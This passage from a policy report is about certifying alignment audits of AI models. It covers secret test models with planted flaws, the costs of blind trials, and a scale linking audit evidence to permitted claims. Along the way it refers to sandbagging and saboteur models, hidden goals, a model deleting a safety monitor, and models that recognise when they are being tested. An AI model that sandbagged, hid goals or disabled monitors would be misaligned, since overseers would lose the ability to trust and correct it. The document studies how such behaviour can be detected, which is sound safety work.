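Whoever holds the test models must keep them secret from auditors and from the developers of audit methods. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and audit agent publicly, which was right for research but means the collection can't be used as a secret exam. A certifier could use public models for practice and confidential ones for certification, then publish the confidential models once they were no longer needed for certification.

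A government institute is the most plausible holder of the test models. AISI has already built sandbagging models and run a blind trial, and Britain's new measurement centre could do the scoring. An accreditor could hold the models instead if it had the staff and didn't sell audits. Developers would still have to help, because trials on current frontier models require access to the weights or to the company's training systems. A developer that planted the flaws would know the answers, so it shouldn't enter its own audit method in the trial. The institute's staff could instead choose and plant the flaws on the developer's premises.

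Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections for audit material in general. Developers would promise not to keep the tests or train on them without permission. Auditors could also add distinctive text, called canary data, to the tests so they can later check whether a model has trained on them. Secure computing environments could let auditors and developers work together without revealing their secrets to each other. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such system, but only with small models outside production.

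The holder should also limit what it tells candidates. If auditors can retake the trial and see which verdicts were wrong, they can work out the answers over a few attempts. Taylor and colleagues used the same models in both phases of the main game and, for this or a similar reason, gave the auditors no results between phases.

### What a trial would cost

The time and money required depend mainly on how thorough each audit is. The saboteur experiment took one person about 24 minutes per model, and the first phase of the sandbagging game took 32 person-hours per model. The table multiplies these figures, and Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate for a basic AAL-1 audit, by the number of models in trials where half the models are flawed and the auditor makes no errors. It leaves out the cost of training the models.

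| Standard for both error rates | Models | Quick reading by one person | As in the sandbagging game | Full basic audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 10% false alarms | 58 | 23 hours | 1,900 hours | $17 million to $35 million |
| 95% and 5% | 118 | 47 hours | 3,800 hours | $35 million to $71 million |
| 99% and 1% | 598 | 239 hours | 19,100 hours | $179 million to $359 million |

Almost any government could afford the quick version. The middle version at the 90% standard would take one person about a year of work, though computing and model training could easily cost more than the labour. A trial of full audits would be expensive, but much of the price of a commercial audit pays for negotiating access and studying one company's procedures, which a trial could skip. Every auditor who used the method could rely on the same trial, so its cost would be shared. Each auditor would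 then need only a smaller test of skill, perhaps with ten models.

A trial of quick audits, however, validates the method only for quick audits. Error rates might be lower if auditors later spent weeks with each model, and higher if they used the method on a much larger system.

### Matching claims to evidence

A regulator could let auditors use any method but restrict what they conclude from it, rather than either approving or banning the method. The scale below is this report's synthesis, and no accreditor uses it. Its thresholds are a judgement about what a buyer or regulator could reasonably rely on.

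| Validation | Evidence | What an auditor may report | What an auditor may not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No blind trial, or one that has lapsed | What the auditor did and found, and that the method's error rates are unknown | Any reassurance from finding nothing |
| Some | A blind trial with flawed and sound models, but too few models or recipes for the strong standard | The measured error rates with their uncertainty, and that the method found none of the tested flaws here | That the model probably has no hidden goals |
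| Strong | At least 90% sensitivity and at most 10% false alarms, each with 95% confidence, on new kinds of flaw from independent recipes; similar results from a second group; performance that holds when the model suspects a test; no unexplained conflict with later incidents | That the tested kinds of flaw are unlikely in this version, with the assumed starting risk | That the model is aligned or safe |

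Auditors can be useful before their methods are validated. If a transcript shows a model deleting a safety monitor, people can take it seriously without knowing the auditor's error rate. Auditors can also report on procedure, which doesn't require a theory of hidden goals. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who reproduced a company's capability tests and confirmed that "the release gate was followed for this deployment".

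Sometimes an auditor is right to reach no conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested that the results were unreliable. A certification scheme should protect auditors who do this. If a developer could replace them with a firm willing to sign, they would lose work for being candid.

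The audit method from the saboteur experiment would fall in the "some" category for overt sabotage, but the uncertainty is so wide that an honest report of the result would reassure few people. The agent tested on 56 planted models doesn't qualify yet, because its trial included no sound models. Adding some would be a fairly easy improvement. No method qualifies as strong for concealed goals.

The scale would also affect how auditors treat developers' own conclusions. When Anthropic cites its alignment assessment as a reason to think severe misalignment is unlikely, an auditor could report that conclusion as the company's judgement but not as the result of a validated test.

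Auditors should specify which system each claim applies to. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold (the software around a model) raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum but left another's unchanged. A result for a model tested without a scaffold may therefore not hold once a customer connects the model to tools. The paper recommends that evaluators report the configuration they tested and which claims about real use their evidence supports.

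### If the proof is never complete

One objection is that nobody will ever finish this list. Researchers can't label naturally arising hidden goals that they haven't found, models change faster than they can run trials, and some tests may always be recognizable as tests. Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem. If certification has to wait for complete proof, opponents of oversight could use that requirement to postpone every credential indefinitely.

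A method can be useful with a high error rate as long as people know the rate, so complete proof isn't necessary. In the earlier example, a clean result from an audit with 50% sensitivity was still worth having, provided that nobody removed other safeguards because of it. A certifier could therefore approve a method for detecting overt sabotage at a modest measured sensitivity and state that the approval doesn't cover concealed goals. The scale also lets audits continue while the evidence improves. A rule against hidden shareholdings doesn't require any of these trials.

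The objection is stronger for the goals people fear most. If no method ever reaches the strong standard for detecting deliberate concealment, auditors will be certified only for easier problems, and the public may assume that the certificate covers the harder ones. Lowering the standard would make that mistake more likely. A regulator would do better to publish the failed trials and base decisions on evidence that doesn't require knowing a model's goals, such as what the model can do and how well monitors limit the damage.

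Demanding proof may also fail to produce any, because nobody has to pay for it. Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse" while concrete evidence is so scarce. A law that postpones certification should therefore fund the trials, name who will run them and set a date for publishing the results, whether or not any method passes. The first could be the 58-model trial, which requires about 23 hours of reading in its quick form.
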